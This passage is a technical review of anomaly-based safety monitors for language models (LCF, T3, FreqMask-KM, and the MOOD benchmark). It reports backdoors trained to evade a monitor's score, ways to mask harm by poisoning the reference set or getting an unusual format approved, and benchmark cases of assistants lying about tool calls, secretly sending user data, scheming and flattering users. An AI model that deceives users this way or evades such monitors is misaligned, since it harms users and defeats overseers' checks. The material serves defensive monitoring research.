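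LCF's results also show that combining layers can hide a signal in one of them. For one backdoor on Llama, LCF missed 30% of triggered prompts, while a version using only the third-from-last layer missed 0.5%. Suppose a prompt has z = 4 in one of 32 independent layers and is otherwise typical. With both thresholds set for 10% false alarms, a monitor of that layer misses about 0.3% of such prompts, and one that combines all 32 misses about a third. But the builder has to know which layer to monitor. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer version missed 70% of the triggered prompts for a backdoor that LCF caught every time.

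Attackers can also train against the score. Min and colleagues added D to the training loss of three backdoors on Llama to lower the scores of triggered prompts. With the strongest penalty, one of the three got past LCF 76.5% of the time. The single-layer version was much easier to evade.

On unmodified models, LCF flagged between 62% and 100% of jailbreak prompts, depending on the model and the technique. It also flagged every injected text instruction in emails and in questions about code. The injection tests required a reference set of normal emails or code questions, because a set of general instructions did not transfer. Standardisation can't solve this problem, because even harmless emails differ from the general instructions in the reference set.

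### Is the signal in low-variance coordinates?

Min and colleagues standardise because, they write, the most useful anomalies appear in coordinates that barely vary on normal prompts. This would support the view that raw distances fail because of scale, but they don't test the claim directly. They compared 16 possible signals on Llama, including cosine similarity and vector norms, and the difference between layers best separated triggered from normal prompts. That result supports step 1 but doesn't show how to weight the coordinates.

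As an example of what a direct test could find, suppose 4,000 coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1, another 96 have a standard deviation of 10, and all are independent. An anomaly shifts every coordinate in one of the two groups by one standard deviation. The table gives the AUROC when the anomaly score is the distance from the mean.

| Shifted coordinates | Raw distance | After standardisation |
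|---|---|---|
| 4,000 with low variance | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 96 with high variance | 1.00 | 0.77 |

If the claim is right, raw distances should do much worse than standardised ones on the same prompts. If raw distances do as well or better, the signal comes from something else. Testing this would need only the activations that LCF already collects.

Min and colleagues also confuse coordinates with directions when they write that standardisation gives more weight to low-variance directions. Standardisation rescales each coordinate separately, so, like the diagonal version of the Mahalanobis distance, it gives no extra weight to a broken relationship between coordinates.

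### Neighbourhoods of text embeddings

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compares texts instead of activations. Its monitor, T3, turns each text into three vectors, one from each of three embedding models, and scales every vector to length 1. It then computes four statistics for each embedding model. In the definitions below, an item's ball is the smallest ball centred on the item that contains its k nearest neighbours.

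- **Precision:** whether the new text lies in the ball of at least one reference example.
- **Density:** how many reference examples have a ball that contains the new text, divided by k times the size of the reference set.
- **Recall:** the share of reference examples that lie in the new text's own ball.
- **Coverage:** whether at least one reference example lies in the new text's own ball.

This gives 12 numbers per text. T3 fits a Gaussian mixture model or a one-class support vector machine to these numbers for safe texts, then flags new texts that are improbable under the fitted model.

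As in Mahalanobis++, scaling vectors to length 1 does not change the imbalance between coordinates, so large coordinates can still determine which points are nearest neighbours. The effect is probably small here, because most embedding models in Parupudi's comparison had coordinates of fairly equal size.

Scale can become a problem again when T3 combines the 12 numbers. Precision and coverage are either 0 or 1, but Ganguly and colleagues prove that density averages 1/m for normal texts, where m is the number of reference examples. They split their reference set of about 40,000 texts into two halves, so m is about 20,000 and the average density is about 0.00005. In a one-class support vector machine that uses Euclidean distances, density would have practically no influence unless the builder rescaled it first. A Gaussian mixture model could adapt to the difference in scale.

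Precision is also sensitive to outliers. An isolated reference example has distant neighbours and therefore a large ball. If its k-th neighbour is 1.2 away, any new text with a cosine similarity above 0.28 to that example counts as inside the safe region. One odd reference example can therefore make precision miss many attacks. It barely affects density, which depends on how many balls contain the new text rather than on whether at least one does.

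Recall and coverage, unlike precision and density, depend on the other texts that arrive with the new one, because T3 finds the neighbours for the new text's own ball among the texts under test. Suppose k is 5 and an attack lies at a distance of 1 from every normal text. If the batch contains 100 near-copies of the attack, the attack's ball is tiny and contains no reference examples, so recall and coverage are both 0. If the attack is the only one of its kind, its ball must reach five normal texts. It then probably contains reference examples too, and both statistics look normal. Harmful texts are therefore easier to detect with recall and coverage in a benchmark that has thousands of similar ones than in a service where they are rare.

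Ganguly and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, which is closer to the test that premise 4 requires. On 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the Euclidean distance from the mean of the safe texts reached an AUROC of 0.733, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944. Both distances used the same embeddings, so the gain came from reweighting them. A poor weighting can therefore cause many errors in a text monitor. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the coordinates' individual spreads from the effect of their correlations, but adding the diagonal version of the Mahalanobis distance would.

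T3's main results look even better, but the tests compared offensive tweets with safe texts of a different kind. The tweets came from two collections, OffensEval and Davidson, while the safe texts came from the same kind of data T3 uses as its reference, which is mainly instructions to chatbots. At a threshold that caught 95% of harmful texts, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe texts on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing system. A detector that could only tell tweets from instructions would also do very well on these tests. Harmless tweets from the same collections would have made a better comparison.

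The same objection applies to other languages. Ganguly and colleagues report consistent results across more than 14 languages after fitting T3 to English texts only. If the harmful texts are in many languages and the safe ones are in English, a detector that flagged every non-English text would get the same result. To learn whether T3 flags harmless conversations in Swahili, for example, researchers have to include such conversations among the safe texts.

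### Clusters of sparse features

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, combine clustering with a sparse autoencoder. Their detector FreqMask-KM uses the activation at the last token of the model's answer, and it works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder with 16,384 features on about 206,000 safe examples, and compute the features z of each example.
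2. Group the safe examples with k-means, using Euclidean distance between their features.
3. Select the k features that are active in the most safe examples. This selection, the mask, is the same for every cluster.
4. For a new item, find the nearest cluster centre μ_c and add up the absolute differences |z_j − μ_cj| over the selected features.

Activation scale affects the autoencoder before clustering starts. If all activations are c times as large, the autoencoder's squared reconstruction error grows by a factor of c² but its penalty on active features grows only by a factor of c, so the penalty must be c times as strong to have the same effect. Typical activation size differed by a factor of up to 34 between the six models in the study. Chen and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.01 for four models, 3 for Gemma 4 26B, and 300 or 700 for GPT-oss 20B. These strengths differ by a factor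 of up to 70,000, and activation size alone would explain at most a factor of 34, so most of the difference must have other causes.

FreqMask-KM doesn't standardise the features in steps 2 and 4, so features with large values have the most influence on the clusters. The same is true of the score, but the effect is smaller because the differences are not squared. The mask limits which features count, but it selects them by how often they are active, not how large they are.

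The table compares FreqMask-KM with a Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations and with a linear probe trained on labelled examples. Each cell gives the AUROC, then recall at a 5% false positive rate, both averaged over three collections of harmful material.

| Model | FreqMask-KM | Mahalanobis | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937, 45.7% | 0.913, 40.9% | 0.972, 90.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914, 67.5% | 0.892, 45.8% | 0.993, 96.4% |
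| Qwen3 8B | 0.915, 42.9% | 0.914, 45.8% | 0.993, 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900, 53.5% | 0.843, 42.1% | 0.990, 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856, 26.4% | 0.901, 64.1% | 0.983, 94.2% |

On Llama, the AUROCs of FreqMask-KM and the probe differ by only 0.035, but the probe detects twice as many harmful items. FreqMask-KM does slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance on most models but much worse on Gemma. A Gaussian mixture model on standardised activations has an average AUROC of 0.903, against 0.904 for FreqMask-KM, so FreqMask-KM's elaborate choice of features gains little over simple standardisation.

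These results may also be too favourable, because the researchers chose the number of clusters and the size of the mask for each model by AUROC, which requires harmful examples. With 100 clusters on Qwen3, the AUROC was 0.378 with a mask of 50 features and 0.915 with a mask of 200. On Gemma, the smaller mask did better (0.820 against 0.549), so a builder without harmful examples would not know which size to use.

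The mask also discards potentially useful features. A feature that responds to instructions for making explosives and is never active on safe text can't be among the most frequently active ones. Johnston and colleagues' simplest score instead counted only features that had never been active in the reference set.

### Which features are active, or how strongly

To test whether feature strength matters, Chen and colleagues changed the distance that k-means uses. One version groups examples by the Euclidean distance between feature values. The other uses the Hamming distance, which ignores strength and counts the features active in only one of the two examples. Both versions use strength in the final score. For each model, the table gives the best AUROC over the same range of masks and cluster counts.

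| Model | Clusters by strength | Clusters by active features only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.860 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.902 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.851 | 0.897 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.762 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.745 | 0.759 |

For GPT-oss, Chen and colleagues compare the AUROC of 0.897 for the Hamming distance with 0.900 for clustering by strength. The 0.900 comes from a mask of 50 features, smaller than any they tried with the Hamming distance. In another of their experiments, which used the same range of settings as the Hamming result, clustering by strength scored 0.851, the figure shown in the table. Ignoring strength therefore helped on GPT-oss when both methods were tested over the same range of settings.

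Including strength clearly helped on Llama and Ministral, but part of the gain on Ministral may be due to unstable results across cluster counts. With strength included and a mask of 200 features, Ministral's AUROC was 0.767 with 25 clusters, 0.914 with 50 and 0.768 with 100. Changing the number of clusters made as much difference as ignoring strength.

The researchers also compared the safe and harmful items within each cluster. For each group, they listed the selected features that were active in more than half of the items, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The median over clusters was at least 0.94 for every model, so safe and harmful items typically activate nearly the same selected features. FreqMask-KM must therefore separate them mainly by how strongly those features activate, and its ranking depends on the features' relative scale.

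The pattern of active features may still carry signal, because the mask contains only features that are common on safe text, and the analysis ignores those active in fewer than half of the items. Chen and colleagues also write that scores based on how strongly features activate beat a score based only on which features are active, but their comparison doesn't include a score of the second kind. It covers sums of absolute differences, Euclidean distance and a Mahalanobis distance within each cluster.

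The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the features' unequal spreads, so it should have done better than the sum of absolute differences if those spreads were the main problem. It did better on Gemma (0.785 against 0.762) and GPT-oss (0.860 against 0.851), but worse on Llama (0.848 against 0.937) and Qwen3 (0.770 against 0.915). This is only weak evidence against scale as the cause, because small clusters make the covariance matrix hard to estimate, and for most models the distance worked best with the largest constant that the researchers added to the matrix's diagonal.

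### One threshold for unequal clusters

Even with well-chosen features, the scale of distances can differ between clusters. Short arithmetic answers may all lie close to the centre of their cluster, while essays may be spread out in theirs. FreqMask-KM applies a single threshold to both clusters.

On Llama, Chen and colleagues set that threshold so that it flagged 5% of all safe items. They then looked at the 98 clusters with at least ten safe items. The threshold flagged no safe items in 71 of these clusters and more than half of the safe items in seven others. Feature scaling won't always correct this, because one cluster can be wider than another in every feature. A builder could divide each score by the typical score in its cluster, which requires no labels.

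The researchers instead used labelled examples to correct the scores. For each cluster c, they replaced the score s with a_c s + b_c, fitting the constants a_c and b_c to those examples. The test included two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the reference set: everyday scenarios with a choice of endings, and ordinary requests for help. Before the correction, FreqMask-KM flagged between 12% and 92% of this unfamiliar harmless text, depending on the model, at the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar harmless items. After a correction fitted to 1% of the harmful items and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, it flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless text.

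The correction learns where harm occurs as well as how wide each cluster is, so the gain doesn't come from scale alone. Half of the harmful items fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless items fell into one to three different clusters. By changing b_c, the correction can raise every score in the harmful clusters and lower every score in the harmless ones. The labelled examples also came from the same two collections as the test items, so the harmless texts were no longer entirely new.

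Clustering can also help people explore data without setting a threshold. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, groups summaries of real conversations to show analysts how people use the company's models. Summarizing takes the place of choosing features, because two conversations can be far apart only if the difference appears in their summaries. A rare form of misuse may end up in a large cluster of harmless conversations and barely shift its centre.

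### What labels can correct

A supervised probe can compensate for a badly scaled feature because it learns its own weights. If those weights are not penalized, dividing a feature by 1,000 makes its best weight 1,000 times as large and leaves every prediction unchanged.

Most probes do have a penalty, usually λ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep them from fitting chance patterns. A feature with small values then needs a large and expensive weight. In the simplest case, a linear model with squared error and one feature of mean 0 and standard deviation s, the penalty multiplies the best weight by

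n s² / (n s² + λ)

where n is the number of labelled examples. The table uses λ = 1.

| Standard deviation of the feature | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

With 1,000 examples, the penalty almost removes the small feature. With 100,000, the probe recovers most of the feature's weight, because the evidence in the labels grows with the number of examples while the penalty stays fixed. Gradient descent has a similar effect to the penalty, since the weights of small features change slowly and may still be too small when training stops. Standardisation therefore matters more for probes trained on few labels.

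A million more safe conversations would give an unsupervised detector a better estimate of s, but would not indicate that the feature deserves more weight. The detector has no errors on labelled examples to learn from, whereas training a probe corrects badly weighted features by adjusting the weights to reduce those errors.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. Linear classifiers trained on raw activations reached AUROCs between 0.961 and 0.988 on the five larger models, even though the activations' scales differed widely between models. The activations therefore contained a strong signal that the unsupervised detectors did not fully use. The original units probably don't explain the Mahalanobis distance's errors, because the researchers added only 0.00001 to the variances, so the inverse was nearly exact. More likely, the distance gave too little weight to the directions that matter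 for harm.

Differences in scale may still have lowered the linear classifiers' recall. On Gemma, at a false positive rate of 5%, the linear classifier's recall was 75.1% with raw activations and 94.2% with autoencoder features. A small neural network reached 91.5% on the raw activations, so they contained signal that the linear classifier missed. Training the linear classifier on standardised activations would show how much of the gap comes from scale.

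Labels helped less with LCF. Min and colleagues trained classifiers on the layer scores z_ℓ of Llama and tested each on a kind of backdoor it had not seen. The best one missed 5.6% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.4% for LCF. Each score reduces a layer's thousands of coordinates to one number, so weighting the scores cannot recover a signal lost in that reduction.

Using labels also makes a monitor depend on known kinds of harm again. AdaptiveGuard, a guard model from 2025, is meant to limit this dependence by measuring the distance to the means of both safe and unsafe examples and retraining on what it flags. If nobody checks the flagged items before retraining, harmless but unfamiliar conversations can become training examples of harm, and the next version will flag similar ones with more confidence.

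## Adding an anomaly score to a safety classifier

A guard model can misjudge kinds of harm that its labels don't cover, and an anomaly detector flags many harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues tested whether the two work better together. Their monitor adds an anomaly score to the guard model's score and flags a conversation if the total is high enough.

### A benchmark of held-out failures

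Released guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar harm because their developers trained them on vast collections of safety data. Researchers would have to discover several new kinds of failure, and developers would probably train the next guard models on those too. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models on safety data that leave out seven known kinds of failure. The underlying language model was probably still trained on text that describes these failures.

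The training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection that Anthropic released in 2022. A language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each reply was to provide the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests monitors on the failures in this table.

| Failure | Conversations | What happens |
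|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | A disguised request, for example in a simple cipher, gets a harmful answer. |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | The assistant claims that a failed or impossible tool call succeeded. |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | The assistant secretly makes an extra call, such as emailing the user's data to someone. |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes code with a security hole. |
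| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant's written reasoning plans to harm the user without being caught. |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully. |
| Controlling | 1,499 | The assistant subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour. |

The prompts in the top four rows are unlike those in the training set. The other three sets pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies.

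Each monitor's threshold is the score that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations exceed. That is only about 22 conversations, so the false positive rate on a new sample of the same kind could easily be 0.6% or 1.4%. The researchers' software, *MOOD Bench*, calibrates on a pool of helpful, harmless and function-calling conversations, and *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* applies one threshold to the whole pool. The rate for one of these groups can therefore be well above 1%.

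### Scores on unequal scales

The guard model's score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the conversation is unsafe. A probability of 50% gives a logit of 0, and 99% gives 4.6. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the final layer's activation is from those of the safe training conversations, and its distances typically range from 50 to 100. Because the two scores are on different scales, adding them raises the same problem as combining unscaled features.

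Suppose the guard model gives conversation X a 99.9% probability of being unsafe and conversation Y a 1% probability. Their logits are 6.9 and −4.6. If X is at a distance of 60 and Y at 75, adding logit and distance gives 66.9 for X and 70.4 for Y, so Y ranks higher although the guard model is almost certain that X is unsafe. This happens because the distances are more spread out than the logits. If the two are independent, with standard deviations of 10 for the distances and 3 for the logits, the distances account for 92% of the variance of the sum. The high level of the distances doesn't affect the ranking, because subtracting 60 from all of them would lower every sum equally.

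Researchers who combine detectors of other kinds usually rescale each score by its values on normal data:

- *Feasibility of Universal Anomaly Detection without Knowing the Abnormality in Medical Images* (2023) divides by the range, so that large scores don't drown out small ones. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) also scales by extreme values. A single stray normal item can stretch such a range, as it does for features.
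- *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) standardises the scores of three driving monitors, which can differ by orders of magnitude.
- *Agentic Ensemble with Vision-Language Models for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses robust scaling, but estimates the scale from the items under test, so a batch full of anomalies could distort it.
- *Combine and Conquer* (2024) argues that min-max scaling leaves the scores with differently shaped distributions, and converts them to p-values instead. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) similarly uses the probability that a familiar item scores at least as high.

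Rank-based p-values, like feature ranks, don't show how extreme an anomaly is. All of these methods make scores comparable in size, but they don't determine how much weight each score should get.

Feng and colleagues use a weighted sum:

S_combined = S_guard + λ · S_OOD

S_OOD is the anomaly score. With λ = 0.1, X scores 12.9 and Y scores 2.9, so X ranks first. The researchers choose the largest λ that does not lower recall on 784 familiar unsafe conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. They do not use unfamiliar conversations to choose λ, because the test would then no longer measure how the monitor handles surprises.

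Under this rule, the units of the distance don't matter. If every distance were ten times as large, the rule would give a λ one-tenth as large, and all the totals would stay the same. The claim about units in premise 3 is therefore false for this remedy.

The drawback of this rule is that it sets the weight on novelty based on familiar harm. Missing one more of the 784 conversations lowers recall by 0.13 points, which is enough to rule out a λ even if it would catch hundreds of unfamiliar failures. The rule also doesn't account for false alarms on unfamiliar harmless conversations, and it makes them more likely by selecting the largest acceptable λ. Finally, because the rule prevents recall on familiar harm from falling, stable recall in the results is not evidence that the anomaly score has no drawbacks.

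### What the anomaly scores add

The table gives recall for monitors based on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, in this case a model trained on the safe conversations. A perplexity of 8 means that the model gives the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/8.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
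|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
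| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without familiar unsafe | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages match the rows only if they include the familiar unsafe conversations. Without these, every monitor's average recall on unfamiliar harm is lower, but the gain from adding both anomaly scores rises from 6.9 to 7.9 points. The leaderboard's overall score is the mean over the unfamiliar sets alone, so it is not directly comparable with the paper's averages.

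A separate comparison of thresholds in the paper gives different averages at the same 1% false positive rate, 43.1% with Mahalanobis and 44.8% with both scores. Each equals the main result for the monitor one column to the left in the table above, so a copying error is likely. In the same comparison, the gain from the Mahalanobis distance depends strongly on the threshold, with 1.2 points at a false positive rate of 0.5% and 12.2 points at 2%.

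The improvement is mainly on jailbreaks and scheming. On insecure code, recall with the Mahalanobis distance is 1.8%, or about 36 of 1,998 conversations. A monitor that flagged 1% of all conversations at random would catch about 20. With both anomaly scores, recall on insecure code and missing tools is below this random baseline.

Perplexity is weak partly because it averages over tokens. Suppose a normal token has a probability of 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. If 10 tokens in a 500-token conversation have a probability of 1/1,000, perplexity rises to just 4.5. If half the tokens instead have a probability of 1/8, it rises to 5.7. A flattering reply with many slightly surprising words can therefore raise perplexity more than a lie about a tool call, which may contain only a few very surprising ones.

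Adding anomaly scores can help more than using a larger guard model. With both scores, the published average for Qwen2.5 1.5B is 36.7%, while a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B reaches 36.0% alone. This doesn't hold for Gemma, where the 2B model reaches 34.8% with both scores and the 27B guard model reaches 40.4% alone.

Both scores together add only 0.4 points to the 27B Gemma model, compared with 6.9 for the 9B model. Feng and colleagues suspect that the larger model's training settings were unsuitable, but it does better than the 9B model when each is used alone as a guard model. Another possible cause is that the rule for choosing λ settled on a very small value, which would explain why recall on familiar harm stayed at exactly 92.6% and the other results barely changed.

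Developers can also collect more varied labels. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on the original data and six of the unfamiliar sets, then tested them on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, recall reached 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool calls, both far higher than with the Mahalanobis distance. Part of this gain comes from similarities between the sets, such as the two kinds of tool deception. Recall on insecure code was only 1.9%, and recall on missing tools was 30.7%, hardly better than after training on hidden tool calls alone.

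### Testing the explanation for the gains

Feng and colleagues plotted the principal components of their Qwen2.5 32B guard model's activations. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay near this line, while the two tool-call sets and insecure code were far from it. The researchers conclude that the Mahalanobis distance helps most with conversations far from the line.

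The paper reports the benefit as the relative change in recall, which is infinite if recall starts at zero. The table shows the same model's absolute recall. The last column is the gain in recall divided by the share of conversations that the guard model missed.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | Gain in points | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.0 | 3% |
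| Hidden tool calls | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 | 3% |
| Jailbreaks | 32.0% | 54.2% | 22.2 | 33% |
| Scheming | 24.8% | 43.4% | 18.6 | 25% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 55.7% | 62.2% | 6.5 | 15% |
| Controlling | 86.3% | 92.5% | 6.2 | 45% |

The distance helps least with the three sets farthest from the line, by both absolute measures. Their relative change is large only because the guard model caught almost none of their conversations.

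The plot is also a poor guide to the Mahalanobis distance because it shows the directions with the most variance, which whitening shrinks the most. A conversation that looks far away in the plot can therefore have an ordinary distance. The detector may also work partly as a second classifier. It is fitted only to safe conversations, so a conversation that moves along the line towards "unsafe" also moves away from the reference set. That would explain why the detector helps detect controlling replies, which look almost familiar in the plot.

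The weighted sum may also suppress some alarms. Feng and colleagues want to flag conversations that are either unsafe or unfamiliar, but a confident "safe" from the guard model can cancel a large distance in the sum. With λ = 0.1, a logit of −9 cancels 90 units of distance. A builder could instead set a separate threshold for each score, each with a 0.5% false-alarm rate on familiar safe conversations. A large distance alone would then raise an alarm, the total false-alarm rate on those conversations would be at most 1%, and the scores would not need a common scale. Measuring the recall of the distance alone on each test set would show how many alarms the sum suppresses.

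The researchers also suggest that a guard model's activations lose distinctions that did not matter in its training data. For insecure code, this would mean that the signal is missing from the activations, which is the alternative to premise 4. But a detector that used the pretrained model's activations, before any safety training, caught 0.0% of insecure code, so safety training can't be the whole explanation. Training a guard model on some of the insecure code and testing it on the rest would show whether a classifier with labels can find the signal.

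### Which tokens the detector reads

For Gemma 2 9B, the researchers compared three ways to get one vector per conversation: averaging the activations of all tokens, taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens, and using only the last token. The table gives the published average recall for the guard model combined with each version of the Mahalanobis distance. The guard model alone has an average recall of 38.8%.

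| Source of the activations | Average over tokens | Largest value | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Guard model | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The anomaly score adds much only when it is computed from the last token of the model trained as a safety classifier. Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, which adjusts the last token to separate safe from unsafe conversations, and to the fact that only the last token can draw on the whole conversation. The results support the first explanation, because the pretrained model's last token can also draw on the whole conversation, yet it does no better than the average over tokens. The results also suggest that massive activations, which can distort an average, are not the main reason averaging does poorly, since using the last token to avoid them brings no gain in the pretrained model.

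The rule for choosing λ gives a small weight to a distance that ranks familiar unsafe conversations poorly. The result is then close to that of the guard model alone, however many unfamiliar unsafe conversations the distance could detect. The 39.3% may therefore reflect a small λ more than a weak detector. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages over tokens in the second-to-last layer and uses the distance to the nearer of its safe and unsafe means. Familiar unsafe conversations therefore get small distances, and Feng and colleagues' rule would probably give such a distance very little weight.

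### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues tested their monitors on the 500 harmless Swahili conversations. The table compares the false alarms with the published average recall. "Stated uncertainty" comes from a language model instructed to rate how sure it is whether a conversation is acceptable.

| Monitor, Gemma 2 9B | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
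| With stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance has 1.7 points higher recall than perplexity but raises nine times as many false alarms on Swahili. The guard model's 0.0% false alarm rate on Swahili is weak evidence that it handles the language well, because the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations. A model that labeled everything in Swahili safe would also score 0.0%.

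Even a small share of unfamiliar harmless conversations can cancel the benefit of adding the distance. If 1% of a service's harmless conversations are as unfamiliar as these, the overall false positive rate with the Mahalanobis distance is about 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 98.4%, or 2.0%. The guard model alone has an average recall of 44.1% at a 2% false positive rate on familiar conversations, so the distance adds only 0.7 points of recall for about the same number of false alarms.

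*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that researchers should judge monitors by how well they reject a model's wrong predictions, not by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. For language models, Tint argues in *PROOD* that detection methods confuse harmless and dangerous prompts partly because they ignore the model's response. However, the MOOD monitors process the whole conversation, and the Mahalanobis distance still flags nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations.

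### How 20 examples can quieten the detector

Feng and colleagues give no calculation to explain why 20 Swahili examples were enough to prevent most of the false alarms, but the contamination bound gives a rough estimate. If all 85,164 training conversations were safe, the 20 additions would make up 0.023% of the reference set, and the centre of the added group could be at most 65 standard deviations from the mean. If half were safe, the share would be 0.047% and the limit would be 46 standard deviations.

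For a single feature with a threshold of 3, such limits would hide nothing. But Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 coordinates, so an ordinary conversation is about √3,584, or 60, standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the threshold for the distance alone is 100, the top of the typical range, and Swahili conversations are all shifted by 150 standard deviations in one direction but otherwise vary like English ones.

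| Reference set | Shift after rescaling | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| No Swahili | 150 | 162 |
| 20 Swahili, 85,164 others | 60 | 85 |
| 20 Swahili, 42,582 others | 44 | 74 |

Under these assumptions, 20 examples can widen the covariance enough to stop the detector flagging Swahili, though they shift the mean by at most 0.07 standard deviations. The result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 80, the detector would still flag Swahili even with the larger reference set. The result also depends on Swahili conversations differing from English ones in similar ways, since 20 examples can widen the covariance in at most 20 directions. The 7.6% that the monitor still flags may differ in other ways.

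The same calculation applies to harmful examples. If 20 similar harmful conversations entered the reference set with the label "safe", the detector could stop flagging that kind of harm. This would be masking with less than 0.05% of the reference set contaminated.

Feng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to check their training data, but this check is too inaccurate to rule out such contamination. The judge marked 0.3% of the training conversations, or about 250, as Swahili. Nearly all of these must be errors, because even a much smaller number of real Swahili conversations would have prevented most of the false alarms. The judge's error rate is therefore more than ten times the level of contamination that matters here.

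Robust covariance estimation would exclude a few harmful examples from the estimate, but it would also exclude the 20 harmless Swahili conversations, so the false alarms would return. The builder would have to exempt approved examples, which again requires someone to decide which ones are harmless.

Feng and colleagues respond to the problem of benign novelty by arguing that developers can easily add harmless anomalies to the training data after verifying them, and that some false alarms may be worth accepting to catch catastrophic failures. The experiment supports the claim that few examples are needed. But verification works only if reviewers read the alarms, understand the language or file format, and recognise kinds of harm nobody has described yet. With subtle failures such as scheming or a hidden tool call, a hurried reviewer could approve 20 harmful conversations as easily as 20 harmless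 ones. Attackers could also send harmless messages in an unusual format until reviewers approve it, then use the same format for an attack.

Even correct reviews can weaken detection. The 20 examples reduce the distance of any conversation shifted in the same direction, so a harmful request in Swahili probably looks more normal after the update. Average recall stayed at 44.8%, but none of the seven harmful test sets is in Swahili. Scoring harmful Swahili conversations before and after the update would show how much detection the developer loses in exchange for fewer false alarms.
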